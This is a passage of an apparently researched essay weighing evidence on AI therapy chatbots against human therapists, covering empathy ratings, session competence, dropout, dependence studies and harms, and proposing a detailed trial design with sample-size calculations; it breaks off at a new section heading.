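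Within the app group, anxiety fell faster in people who completed more of the AI's guided therapy sessions. But when McFadyen and colleagues compared these users with people who had actually used the workbook, the app users' anxiety and depression fell no faster, although their everyday functioning improved more. The randomised result doesn't rule out a benefit from guided sessions, because only about three in ten app users completed any, but it shows that using an app can be clearly linked to recovery even when the app does no better than a workbook.

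### Single replies

The best-known comparisons of empathy use single replies. In a 2023 study, health professionals compared answers from doctors on a Reddit forum with answers from ChatGPT. Quartz reports that they preferred ChatGPT's answers 78.6% of the time, and judged 45.1% of them empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. But ChatGPT's answers were also longer, with a median of 211 words compared with 52 for the doctors'. In a 2025 study of couple therapy, 830 people rated ChatGPT's answers to written scenarios as warmer than those of 13 licensed therapists, and couldn't reliably tell which were which. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, AI also outscored the experts, who were trained crisis responders.

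In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026), four Danish psychologists and an open-weight model, Llama 3.1, replied to the same five messages from fictitious patients with persistent physical symptoms. The psychologists typically spent 18 minutes on each reply, and their replies were similar in length to the model's. Fifty-four clinicians then scored the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing their source.

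The clinicians rated the AI and the psychologists almost the same for overall quality (4.00 and 3.96). The AI scored higher on empathy (4.31 against 4.08, *d* = 0.42) and slightly lower on helpfulness. So length probably isn't the only reason AI seems empathetic, though it may explain much of the very large gap on Reddit. Some clinicians commented that the AI's replies were generic, too empathetic or not challenging enough. A reply can therefore be rated highly for empathy even when it is more empathetic than the patient needs.

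The blinding was also incomplete. The clinicians correctly identified 79% of the human replies and 63% of the AI replies, when guessing would give 50%. Their opinions of AI, good or bad, could therefore have affected their ratings.

AI had a larger lead over beginners. In *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression*, Napiwotzki, Laue and colleagues (2025) gave ten written scenarios to six models and eight trainee psychotherapists. Two experts rated the answers without knowing who wrote them, and gave the models an average of 4.33 out of 5 for empathy and the trainees 3.14. After a five-hour workshop and five weeks with the course materials, the trainees scored 3.64 on the same scenarios. The models, which had now been given the materials too, scored about the same as before. The trainees had 90 minutes to answer the scenarios and 20 multiple-choice questions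 by hand, so some of the gap may reflect how much they had time to write.

### Full sessions

Conducting a whole session is harder, because the therapist has to choose a technique and fit it to the client. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot conducted 30-minute CBT sessions with 65 students who had mild to moderate problems such as perfectionism or nervousness about giving presentations. A second model tracked the time and prompted the first to move on to each new stage.

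Dolan (2026) describes in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* a study in which graduate students scored transcripts of 65 chatbot therapy sessions. The researchers compared the results with scores from 18 earlier studies of human therapists. The chatbot averaged 38.1 points after adjustment and the humans 40.3. Only 30 of the chatbot's sessions reached the pass mark of 40. It did better than the humans on general skills such as warmth and collaboration, but worse on specific technique. It often failed to identify the client's key beliefs or to adapt its methods to the person.

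The comparison depends heavily on which humans the researchers included. The chatbot scored 0.30 standard deviations below the humans overall. But it was only 0.08 below them in the six most rigorous studies, which was not a significant difference, and 0.52 above them in five studies of medium quality, so the humans' lead comes mostly from the weakest studies. The raters knew they were scoring an AI, and different people had scored the therapists.

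The American Psychiatric Association's *New Research* (May 2025) reported a result that favoured humans more clearly. Seventy-five mental health professionals and trainees scored one transcript from a human therapist and one from ChatGPT, and rated the human higher. With only one transcript of each, though, the study can't show whether the gap reflects a difference between humans and AI or just between two conversations.

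Limbic's very high scores are hard to reconcile with these results. Its added system may really be better at technique. But the clinicians in Limbic's study also didn't know which transcripts came from AI, and the therapists had to work by text, whereas many therapists in the earlier studies were scored from recordings of ordinary sessions.

### What a higher score is worth

If judges can tell which therapists are more skilful, those therapists' clients should improve more. Researchers have tested this many times with human therapists. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) combined studies in which trained judges rated sessions of face-to-face therapy. Across 32 samples with 4,082 patients, the correlation between rated competence and outcome was 0.17, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.26.

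Most of those studies did not account for several patients having the same therapist. If a likeable therapist also scores well on technique, each of her patients who recovers looks like evidence that technique works. In seven studies that accounted for who treated whom, the correlation was only 0.03. But these had just 517 patients, and the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.21, so the true correlation could still be 0.17.

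A correlation tells us how much better an outcome to predict for a therapist with a higher rating:

predicted gain = correlation × lead in ratings × standard deviation of outcomes

The lead is measured in standard deviations. At the start of the trial by McFadyen and colleagues, PHQ-9 scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points. With a correlation of 0.17, a lead of one standard deviation predicts an improvement of 0.17 × 1 × 5 = 0.85 points. The table also includes estimates from two earlier reviews that Power and colleagues cite.

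| Evidence | Correlation | Predicted PHQ-9 gain |
|---|---|---|
| 32 samples, therapist ignored | 0.17 | 0.85 points |
| 7 samples, therapist taken into account | 0.03 | 0.15 points |
| 2010 review, various therapies | 0.07 | 0.35 points |
| 2014 review of CBT, all outcomes | 0.24 | 1.2 points |
| 2014 review of CBT, depression only | 0.38 | 1.9 points |

The highest estimate would matter to a clinic, but it comes from a review of only seven studies. With an estimate of 0.17 and two therapists rated one standard deviation apart, a random client of the higher-rated therapist would do better than a random client of the other about 55% of the time.

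These figures may understate the importance of skill. Therapists in clinical trials get training and supervision that make them more alike, which weakens any correlation between skill and outcomes. Judges' marks are also imprecise. If only 60% of the variation in the marks reflected real differences in skill, a correlation of 0.17 between marks and outcomes would imply one of 0.17 ÷ √0.6, or about 0.22, between skill and outcomes. The higher figure is a reason to train therapists well, but 0.17 still describes how well a researcher who has only the marks can predict outcomes.

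Skill may also matter more for some problems than for others. Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues (2012), in *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*, found a strong link between competence and outcome (*β* = 0.59 on one anxiety measure) when judges rated videos using a scale designed for that treatment. If that result is typical, technique is a bigger concern for chatbots than warmth, and technique was where the chatbot in the student study was weakest. But *A new short version of the Cognitive Therapy Scale Revised (CTSR-4)* lists four studies of CBT that found only weak links between competence and outcome, and three that found none.

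Ratings of skill might predict outcomes best at the extremes. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* cites a study in which outcomes did not improve steadily with therapists' competence, but the most competent 10% of therapists had better results and the least competent 10% had the worst. If the same is true of chatbots, a chatbot's bad sessions could matter more than its average score.

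### When researchers raised the scores

All of these correlations could be misleading, because cooperative clients make a therapist look skilful and also tend to recover. An experiment avoids this problem by improving only some therapists' skills. *Effects of competence feedback on therapist competence and patient outcome* describes an experiment in which 67 trainee therapists treated 114 patients with major depression over 20 sessions of CBT. During the treatment, half the trainees received feedback on their competence, including scores and short suggestions for improvement.

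*Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* found that feedback made the trainees more competent, but their patients' depression did not improve more and the alliance was no better. This counts against a strong effect of rated skill but can't rule out a weak one, since a trial with about 57 patients in each group can reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. Even if feedback had raised competence by a full standard deviation, a correlation of 0.17 would predict a difference in outcomes about a third as large as the trial could reliably detect.

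### From a therapist's score to a chatbot's

We can use the same formula to estimate the difference in outcomes that Limbic's lead might predict. If the human and AI scores follow bell curves of equal width, and 74% of AI sessions passed the mark that 10% of human sessions reached, the AI's average was about 1.28 + 0.65 = 1.9 standard deviations above the therapists'. That predicts an advantage of 1.6 PHQ-9 points if the correlation between scores and outcome is 0.17, or 0.3 points if it is 0.03. Clients' ratings of the alliance, which correlate more strongly with outcome, predict no clear advantage for either side.

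Even the figure of 1.6 points depends on a mark meaning the same for a chatbot as for a person. A therapist who asks Martin what the others said at the meeting has probably been following his story and will probably bring it up again next week. A language model can ask the same question in a single session without keeping any record of the answer. Transcript scores could also underestimate a chatbot, because they don't measure whether it is available on Thursday morning, just before Martin has to walk into the room.

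In *AI Agents Are Coming* (2026), Schuster, Plessen and colleagues propose a five-level scale for therapy AI that treats technical ability and clinical effectiveness as separate questions. They argue that even a system that could conduct a whole course of therapy by itself would not necessarily achieve the full effect of treatment. Self-help courses are a precedent, since they present every exercise exactly as designed but, without a therapist's guidance, have sometimes had poorer results than face-to-face therapy.

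## Whether the effects last, and who drops out or is harmed

A chatbot that does better than a therapist at the end of treatment may no longer be ahead a year later. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, most of the AI's lead had disappeared after ten months. Depression often comes back, so a lasting benefit probably depends on whether the client learned something she can use when it does. Someone who felt better because she had a pleasant chat every evening may relapse when the chats stop.

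In an invented example, a chatbot lowers PHQ-9 scores by 5 points more than no treatment, and a therapist lowers them by 4 points more. If the chatbot's benefit shrinks by half every six months and the therapist's by a tenth, after a year the chatbot's benefit is 1.25 points and the therapist's about 3.2.

### Years of follow-up against weeks

Researchers have followed some patients of human therapists for years. Wiles, Thomas and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of cognitive behavioural therapy*, studied 469 British patients who were still depressed despite taking antidepressants. Half received 12 to 18 sessions of CBT as well as their usual care. Nearly four years after joining the trial, they averaged 19.2 on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 63, compared with 23.4 for those who had only usual care. Adjusted for differences at the start, the gap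 was 3.6 points (interval 0.6 to 6.6) on that scale and 1.6 points on the PHQ-9. The benefit was modest, but it was still present more than three years after the therapy ended.

Only 59% of the original patients took part in this follow-up, 64% of the CBT group and 54% of the usual-care group. If patients who had recovered without CBT were the least likely to reply, the results exaggerate its benefit. The comparison with usual care also can't separate the effect of CBT from the effect of the attention that came with it.

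Chatbot trials are much shorter. The 29 trials in a 2026 meta-analysis, *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, lasted between 1 and 16 weeks. Eleven measured symptoms again later, but only one did so as late as six months. The average benefit for depression was *g* = 0.55 at the end of treatment and 0.32 at follow-up. For anxiety it fell from 0.26 to 0.19 and was no longer significant. The benefits may have faded, but only nine trials contributed to the later figure for depression, and their results may have been weaker from the start. More than half of the chatbots followed fixed rules, so these results are weak evidence about current language models.

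A treatment may not need a therapist to have lasting effects. *Long-Term Efficacy of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Self-Help Programs* found that people who had taken online courses with minimal guidance improved by a further 0.20 standard deviations over the next few months. Some of them would have improved anyway, since this figure compares people with their own earlier scores rather than with a control group.

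### Who leaves, and why

Dropout looks similar for chatbots and therapists. Jabir, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, found that 22% of chatbot users dropped out across 41 trials, with 18% dropping out of trials of up to eight weeks and 27% out of longer ones. About one in five clients of human therapists drops out, according to the meta-analysis *Premature discontinuation in adult psychotherapy*. The rate varies widely between groups of patients. *Dropout From Psychological Interventions for Pathological Health Anxiety* found a rate under 10%, while HealthDay's *One in four military personnel drop out of PTSD treatments* (2025) reports 25.6% among military patients with post-traumatic stress.

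These figures don't measure the same thing, though. According to *Client predictors of therapy dropout in a primary care setting*, therapy researchers may count clients who attended too few sessions, left before they recovered, or left without their therapist's agreement. Jabir and colleagues counted people who didn't complete the final questionnaire, so a chatbot user who deleted the app on the second day but completed the questionnaire would count as having stayed. In Limbic's randomised trial, 83% of app users completed the final survey, but average use fell from 21 minutes in the first week to 5 in the sixth.

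Keeping clients may be part of a therapist's skill. HealthDay's *Therapists well being tied to client dropout rates* (2026) describes a study of 12,988 clients on an American digital network, 27.8% of whom left before their third session. Which therapist a client saw accounted for 9.4% of the variation in early dropout. A therapist with average results among clients who stay could still help more people than her colleagues if fewer of her clients leave.

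Dropping out isn't always a bad sign. In *Pragmatic Quasi-Experimental Controlled Trial Evaluating the Outcomes of Blended CBT*, 24 of 44 depressed adolescents dropped out of face-to-face CBT. Four left because their depression had eased, six lacked motivation or confidence in the treatment, and four never started. The other ten moved to more intensive care, some of them after a suicide attempt. A clinic can arrange that move, but a chatbot on its own can usually only recommend it.

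### A treatment that looks better among those who finish

Dropout can reverse the result of a trial. Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 people to a chatbot and 100 to a therapist. In each group, 50 people have fairly simple problems and 30 have harder ones. The other 20 drop out whichever treatment they get. The table shows how far each person's PHQ-9 depression score falls.

| | Chatbot | Therapist |
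|---|---|---|
| 50 people with simpler problems | Finish, 8 points | Finish, 8 points |
| 30 people with harder problems | Leave, 1 point | Finish, 4 points |
| 20 people who leave either treatment | Leave, 1 point | Leave, 1 point |
| **Average among finishers** | **8.0 points** | **6.5 points** |
| **Average among everyone assigned** | **4.5 points** | **5.4 points** |

Among everyone assigned, the therapist did 0.9 points better than the chatbot, and the chatbot didn't help anyone more than the therapist did. The chatbot seems 1.5 points better among those who finished because the people who were hardest to treat dropped out of its group but stayed with the therapist, which lowered her average.

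For this reason, researchers usually prefer to analyse all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to, which is called intention-to-treat analysis. Sixteen of the 29 trials in the meta-analysis of CBT chatbots analysed only people who finished. Intention-to-treat analysis still requires estimating the outcomes of people who stopped answering questionnaires, and a poor estimate can reintroduce the same bias.

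### Constant availability

Between weekly therapy sessions, a chatbot could remind a client to practise a skill she discussed with her therapist, or talk her through it at any hour. If practice makes the skill easier to use, many small benefits could add up to more than a weekly session provides.

But if she asks the chatbot for reassurance whenever she feels anxious, she may never learn that she can cope without it. She may also call her friends less or put off seeing a therapist. Kai's users became less inclined to seek traditional therapy, while Limbic's users who completed guided sessions became, if anything, more inclined to seek it.

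Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any topic. On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes.

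In the finding that drew most attention, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But Fang and colleagues didn't assign how long people used it, and *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* (2025), a published critique, argues that loneliness may have led people to chat more. It adds that the effects were small and average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, but that such light use can't show that chatbots are safe either.

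Another of its criticisms is weaker, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for starting scores. The critique imagines a man whose loneliness score falls from the maximum of 32 to 22, and suggests that his still-high final score would count against the chatbot. But from the study's figures, we would expect someone who began at 32 to finish at roughly 30, so a final score of 22 would count in the chatbot's favour. The adjustment can't, however, account for someone who becomes lonelier and chats more after their relationship ends in the second week.

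### Newer evidence on dependence and displacement

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They had altered the model's internal activity to make each version more or less eager to form a relationship. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than those that avoided a relationship, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people felt about 6 points sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended.

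Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign that dependence is forming. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. This pattern is not a diagnosis of addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that did not find enough evidence that people become truly addicted to chatbots.

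The warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional health over the month, and the interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way rules out all but a tiny one. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). This counts against the idea that talking to a chatbot about one's problems every day gradually improves emotional health, although this model was not given a course of therapy to follow and most participants were not patients.

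To test whether AI displaces human contact, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, for either two weeks or one day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). The two-week group saw more people in person than the one-day group, and their loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more. Their mood and wider well-being did not detectably change. Some participants said they asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to an AI.

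This is the best evidence so far that chatbots displace human contact, but the effect is small, and only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part. Participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3% of the topics they discussed with it concerned relationships or personal reflection. A therapy chatbot might displace more contact, because it offers something people would otherwise seek from a friend, or less, if it encouraged them to go out.

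Even a harmless chatbot can leave people worse off if it replaces something that would have helped them more. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week trial with nearly 300 new university students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, while those who talked to a supportive chatbot did no better than students who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with word games, which were more habit-forming.

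Longer studies are less reliable. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a companion service, twice, about a year apart. Continued companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with people. But only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey, and the researchers didn't assign users to keep or give up a companion.

### Harm from chatbots and from therapists

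In Limbic's trial, 37% of app users and 38% of workbook users reported at least one adverse event over six weeks. These events included falls and stress at work, so the app might have looked dangerous without the workbook group for comparison. The researchers attributed no serious event to the app.

A trial in which no one has a serious event doesn't establish that serious harm is rare. If none of *n* people has such an event, the true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 322 app users, that upper limit is 0.9%, or about 9,000 people in a service with a million users. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, researchers would need to see no serious events among about 30,000 users.

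Human supervision can also hide a chatbot's failures. We can't know, for example, what would have happened to Therabot's users if staff hadn't stepped in. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a 2026 review, notes that leading models still have substantial gaps in safety, particularly in conversations of several turns. A model that handles a single alarming message well could still miss a danger that a person in crisis reveals only gradually.

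Kirk and colleagues also mention lawsuits that followed the deaths of young chatbot users. These cases are a strong reason to investigate, but they don't show how often chatbots harm people, because nobody has counted how many people in similar danger used a chatbot or how many of them it helped.

Therapy can do harm too. In a survey that Mike Crawford and colleagues published in 2016, about 5% of 14,587 people treated by psychological services in England and Wales reported lasting bad effects. Some of them may have blamed therapy for a decline that would have happened anyway. Therapy also often fails to help enough. In the trial by Wiles and colleagues, the depression scores of 57% of the CBT patients who answered the long-term follow-up had not fallen by at least half.

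The 5% figure can't be compared with the absence of serious events in Limbic's trial, because it comes from patients' own judgements of their treatment, while the trial counted only serious events that researchers linked to the app. A chatbot that harmed 2% of its users might be safer or more dangerous than the average therapist, depending on how severe the harm was and how ill the users already were.

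### The people trials leave out

Chatbot trials commonly exclude people with active suicidal thoughts, psychosis or bipolar disorder. Limbic excluded anyone who reported being at risk of harming themselves or others, as well as heavy drinkers and frequent drug users. These exclusions are sensible for an untested treatment, but they remove many of the people a bad reply could harm most.

Trials of human therapy often exclude such patients too, but therapists treat them in ordinary practice and are trained in what to do in an emergency. The patients included in trials can also differ a great deal. Most of those whom Wiles and colleagues followed up had been depressed for at least two years when they joined the trial, and three-quarters also had an anxiety disorder.

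A result from mild cases can therefore be correct for those patients but wrong for a whole clinic. Suppose PHQ-9 scores improve by 0.5 points more with a chatbot than with a therapist for the 80% of patients whom a trial would accept, and by 4 points less for the other 20%. Across the clinic, the average improvement would be 0.4 points smaller with the chatbot (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.4). The clinic could avoid this by assessing patients first and sending the second group to a therapist, but a person who downloads a chatbot at home may not be assessed.

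## What trial would settle the comparison

A single trial could settle how one chatbot compares with skilled therapists for one condition. Depression is a good place to start, because it is common and researchers have already estimated how much therapists differ in treating it.

### Patients, therapists and a chatbot

The patients would come from clinics, and an interviewer would confirm that each of them had major depression. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* recommends recruiting in clinics because online volunteers are often motivated and not in crisis. The trial would accept people who also had an anxiety disorder or drank heavily. It would exclude anyone who had psychosis or needed emergency care, so its results wouldn't apply to them.

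Researchers would choose skilled therapists by how much their past clients had improved, allowing for how ill those clients were at the start. A short record is a poor guide. Its reliability depends on the number of past clients, *k*, and on the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the therapist effect written as a fraction:

reliability = *k* × ICC ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC)

With an ICC of 0.05, the reliability of a therapist's record is 0.51 if it covers 20 past clients and 0.84 if it covers 100. Suppose a therapist's clients improved by 3 PHQ-9 points more than average. We would expect her next clients to improve by about 1.5 points more than average if her record covered 20 people, and 2.5 points more if it covered 100.

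Researchers should therefore require records of about 100 clients per therapist, and could then select the best quarter of therapists. On Saxon and colleagues' figures, this group would be about 1.7 points better than the average therapist. The trial would need about 36 of these top therapists, so researchers would have to check the records of about 144. A second group, drawn at random from the same clinics, would represent ordinary professionals.

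The chatbot should run on a current model. Therabot has the best-known trial, but Hughes (2026) reports in *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* that Therabot is still available only in approved research studies. If the chatbot chosen for the new trial lost, its makers could complain that the researchers had given it poor instructions. To prevent this, several developers could each prepare a chatbot for a short preliminary trial, and the best one would enter the main trial. The result would apply only to that chatbot, since one program can't represent all the others the way 36 therapists can represent skilled therapists.

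### Five groups

Researchers would assign patients at random to one of five groups for 16 weeks.

| Group | What patients receive | What a comparison with the chatbot shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Text conversations at any hour | – |
| Skilled therapists | Weekly sessions, in person or by video | Whether it matches skilled practitioners |
| Skilled therapists, writing | The same therapists, by message only | Whether it matches them in the same medium |
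| Ordinary therapists | Weekly sessions, in person or by video | Whether it matches typical professionals |
| Active control | A friendly chatbot that avoids therapy techniques | Whether its therapy adds anything to conversation |

The same skilled therapists would treat one group of patients in sessions and another in writing, so any difference between the groups would come from the medium and not the therapists. The trial could therefore include only therapists who are willing to write.

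The active control is harder to design. According to Law360, Pamela Scott of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked outside advisers which control groups would be reasonable in chatbot trials, and how to keep participants from knowing whether they had the real treatment. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable* suggests a neutral chatbot that converses without offering therapy. Ordinary ChatGPT, which Kuta and colleagues used as their comparison, would be unsuitable because it may offer some therapy unprompted. Patients in the two chatbot groups needn't know which chatbot they have, so that comparison can be blind, unlike the comparison with therapists.

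It would be wrong to leave depressed people with a control treatment for a year, so after 16 weeks they could choose one of the real treatments. They would keep any medication throughout. One independent safety team would watch all five groups under the same rules. The researchers would count the team's interventions, because a chatbot that often needs them isn't treating patients by itself.

### A year of follow-up

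Assessors who didn't know which treatment a patient had received would interview everyone by telephone after 16 weeks, six months and a year, and rate their depression. Patients would also fill in the PHQ-9 themselves. Interviews aren't fully objective, because the assessor relies on what the patient says.

Before the researchers assigned the treatments, each patient would name a distressing belief and rate it from 0 to 100, as Martin did. Because some distressing beliefs are true, a clinician would judge at the start whether each belief went beyond the evidence, and the comparison would include only those that did.

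Each patient would also name something they had been putting off. For Martin this would be the weekly meeting, and the assessor could ask to see his calendar. If a patient faced a choice with no clearly right answer, such as whether to leave her husband, the assessor would record whether she had made an informed decision and still endorsed it a year later.

### How many patients

The trial has to be large enough to show that the chatbot is no more than 0.3 standard deviations worse than skilled therapists. If the two are truly equal, researchers would want a 90% chance of showing this. If the chatbot is really worse by the full margin, they would want at most a 2.5% chance of passing it by mistake. The number of patients needed in each group is

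*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (*V*₁ + *V*₂) ÷ margin²

1.96 and 1.28 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the 2.5% error and the 90% chance. *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the variances of the two groups, which both equal 1 if every patient's result is independent. Using the unrounded values of 1.96 and 1.28, the squared term is 10.51, so *n* = 10.51 × 2 ÷ 0.09, or about 234.

But patients who share a therapist tend to have similar results, so ten patients of one therapist tell us less than ten patients of ten therapists. With 10 patients each and an ICC of 0.05, the variance in the therapists' group grows by a factor of

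1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45

The calculation becomes 10.51 × 2.45 ÷ 0.09, or about 287 patients per group. If each therapist treated 30 patients, the trial would need only 14 therapists, but the number of patients would rise to 403 per group.

| Margin (standard deviations) | Patients per group, ignoring therapists | Patients per group, 10 per therapist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85 | 103 |
| 0.3 | 234 | 287 |
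| 0.2 | 526 | 644 |
| 0.15 | 934 | 1,145 |

These figures count only patients who complete the final assessment. If a fifth of those enrolled drop out, the trial must enrol 359 per group, or 1,795 in all. In the Swedish trial of written feedback, about half the final scores were missing, and at that rate each group would need 574. Hlynsson and colleagues also had too few patients to estimate how much improvement rates differed between therapists, so their analysis left this out. Adjusting for patients' starting scores would reduce the number of patients needed, by about a quarter if starting and final scores had a correlation of 0.5.

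The margin of 0.3 is reasonable because it is close to the gap between skilled and average therapists. In Saxon and colleagues' data, PHQ-9 outcomes had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the skilled group's 1.7-point lead is about 0.28 standard deviations. A chatbot only as good as the average therapist would pass about 4% of the time.

The trial would be much less decisive about a chatbot halfway between the two. If the chatbot were really 0.15 standard deviations behind the skilled therapists, it would have a 37% chance of passing, a 37% chance of coming out significantly worse, and a 26% chance of an unclear result. Researchers who expect a gap of that size should plan for the larger numbers at the bottom of the table.

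### What each result would mean

With 287 patients per group, the 95% interval would extend about 0.18 standard deviations either side of the estimate. Because the researchers can estimate this width in advance, they can publish what they will conclude from each possible result before they enrol anyone. This table uses the difference in depression after a year, where a positive number means that the chatbot did better than the skilled therapists.

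| Estimated difference | What the interval excludes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Above +0.18 | Zero and everything below it | The chatbot is better than skilled therapists |
| −0.12 to +0.18 | A shortfall of 0.3 or more | The chatbot does about as well |
| −0.18 to −0.12 | Neither zero nor a shortfall of 0.3 | Open |
| Below −0.18 | Zero and everything above it | Skilled therapists do better |

The first two verdicts would hold only if the skilled therapists had also clearly outperformed the friendly control chatbot after 16 weeks. Otherwise, the tested chatbot might have matched a treatment that wasn't working. If the therapists' lead over the control were 0.3 or less, a margin of 0.3 would have been too wide, and the tested chatbot's lead over the control would be more informative.

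If the skilled therapists beat the chatbot in writing as well as in speech, they must be doing something that doesn't depend on a face or a voice. If they won only in speech, the medium would be the likelier explanation, and a chatbot that spoke might close the gap. Neither result would prove that the therapist's commitment to the client is what helps. A chatbot that lost to the skilled therapists but matched the ordinary ones could still be as good as the therapist most patients would get.

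Missing patients could also leave the comparison unsettled. If a fifth of the chatbot's patients dropped out and ended up 2 PHQ-9 points worse than the analysis assumed, the estimate would shift by about 0.07 standard deviations, enough to reverse a close result. The researchers should state in advance the most pessimistic assumption about these patients under which the result must still hold.

### Separate verdicts for beliefs, moods and decisions

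A chatbot might be better than therapists at changing beliefs but worse at getting people to act. In the petition experiments, an AI's effect on people's opinions barely predicted its effect on whether they signed. If a chatbot were 0.3 standard deviations ahead on beliefs and 0.3 behind on decisions, a combined score would misleadingly show no difference.

A trial that gives separate verdicts needs more patients. If three independent tests each have a 2.5% chance of a mistaken pass, the chance of at least one mistaken pass is 7.3%. Dividing the 2.5% among the three tests keeps that overall chance to 2.5% at most, but raises the number of patients needed from 287 to 368 per group.

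The comparison is hardest to settle for decisions, because a yes-or-no outcome contains less information than a score. If 60% of the therapists' patients did what they had been putting off, the trial would need about 618 patients per group to rule out a shortfall of 10 percentage points. With 287 per group, it could rule out only a shortfall of about 15 points. The trial might well settle the comparison for mood but not for decisions.

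None of this would test whether persuasion is a general skill, as the view that chatbots already persuade better assumes. An inexpensive addition could test this by having each of the 72 therapists also hold 20 text conversations with strangers about government policy. The researchers would then check whether the therapists who changed the most opinions also had the patients who improved most. If the correlation were near zero, its confidence interval would extend about 0.23 either side, which would rule out a strong link, though chance differences between the strangers would make any real link look weaker than it is.

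### When the model changes

After a year of recruitment and a year of follow-up, the chatbot would be at least two years old. But if it were updated during the trial, the result would be an average over more than one model. Hlynsson and colleagues, for example, used OpenAI's o4 model for the first weeks of their trial and GPT-5.1 after that.

The main comparison would be cleaner if the chatbot stayed the same throughout, apart from urgent safety repairs. When a much better model appeared, the researchers could add it as a new group and randomly assign later patients to the old version, the new one or a therapist. They would compare patients using the new version only with others who joined during the same period, because people who seek help in January may differ from those who do so in June.

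Some patients must continue to see therapists each time a new version of the chatbot is tested. Testing each version only against the previous one would cost much less, since it needs no therapists, but small losses can add up. If three successive versions were each 0.1 standard deviations worse than the one before, the last would be 0.3 standard deviations worse than the chatbot that originally matched the therapists.

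The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records a disagreement about how to test systems that keep changing. Nicholas Jacobson, who helped create Therabot, thought developers should keep testing their own models while the FDA audited how they did it. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, called it nearly impossible to evaluate constantly changing systems. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, wanted separate trials for any new therapeutic strategy. Her rule is sensible, but someone has to decide when a model's behaviour has changed enough to count as a new strategy.

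### Time, cost and vendors

A patient would get about 16 hours with a therapist but could use the chatbot every night. The main comparison should allow this difference, because a clinic would offer the chatbot that way. To test whether the extra time explained any advantage for the chatbot, researchers could limit a random half of the chatbot group to an hour a week. With about 144 patients in each half, though, they could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.38 standard deviations. Adjusting for the minutes each patient chose to spend would be a worse test, because a patient's progress can affect how much they write to the chatbot.

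Both treatments would stop after 16 weeks, so that the later interviews could measure which changes lasted. This would slightly understate the chatbot's value, because a clinic could keep offering it at almost no cost.

Sixteen sessions for each of the 1,077 patients assigned to therapists would cost about £1 million at £60 a session. Researchers should add the cost of supervision, safety staff and any other care patients used during the year. Caroline Pearson, whose institute evaluates health technology, told the FDA's advisers that self-guided digital tools for depression and anxiety generally saved money overall, whereas those that included human care raised spending. Researchers should judge whether the chatbot is good value separately from whether it works as well as therapists.

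Vendors could supply their chatbots free and pay into a common fund, but they should not choose the therapists, hold the data or decide whether to publish. Excluding their money would not be enough to make a trial independent. The Kai trial was registered as self-funded, yet its lead researcher is the vendor's chief psychologist. Therapists also have an interest in the outcome, so supporters of both sides should approve the margin and the chatbot's instructions beforehand.

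The trial's plan should be public before the first patient joins. Hlynsson and colleagues registered their trial in April 2026, the month recruitment ended, though an ethics authority had approved the study a year earlier.

### Kai's second experiment

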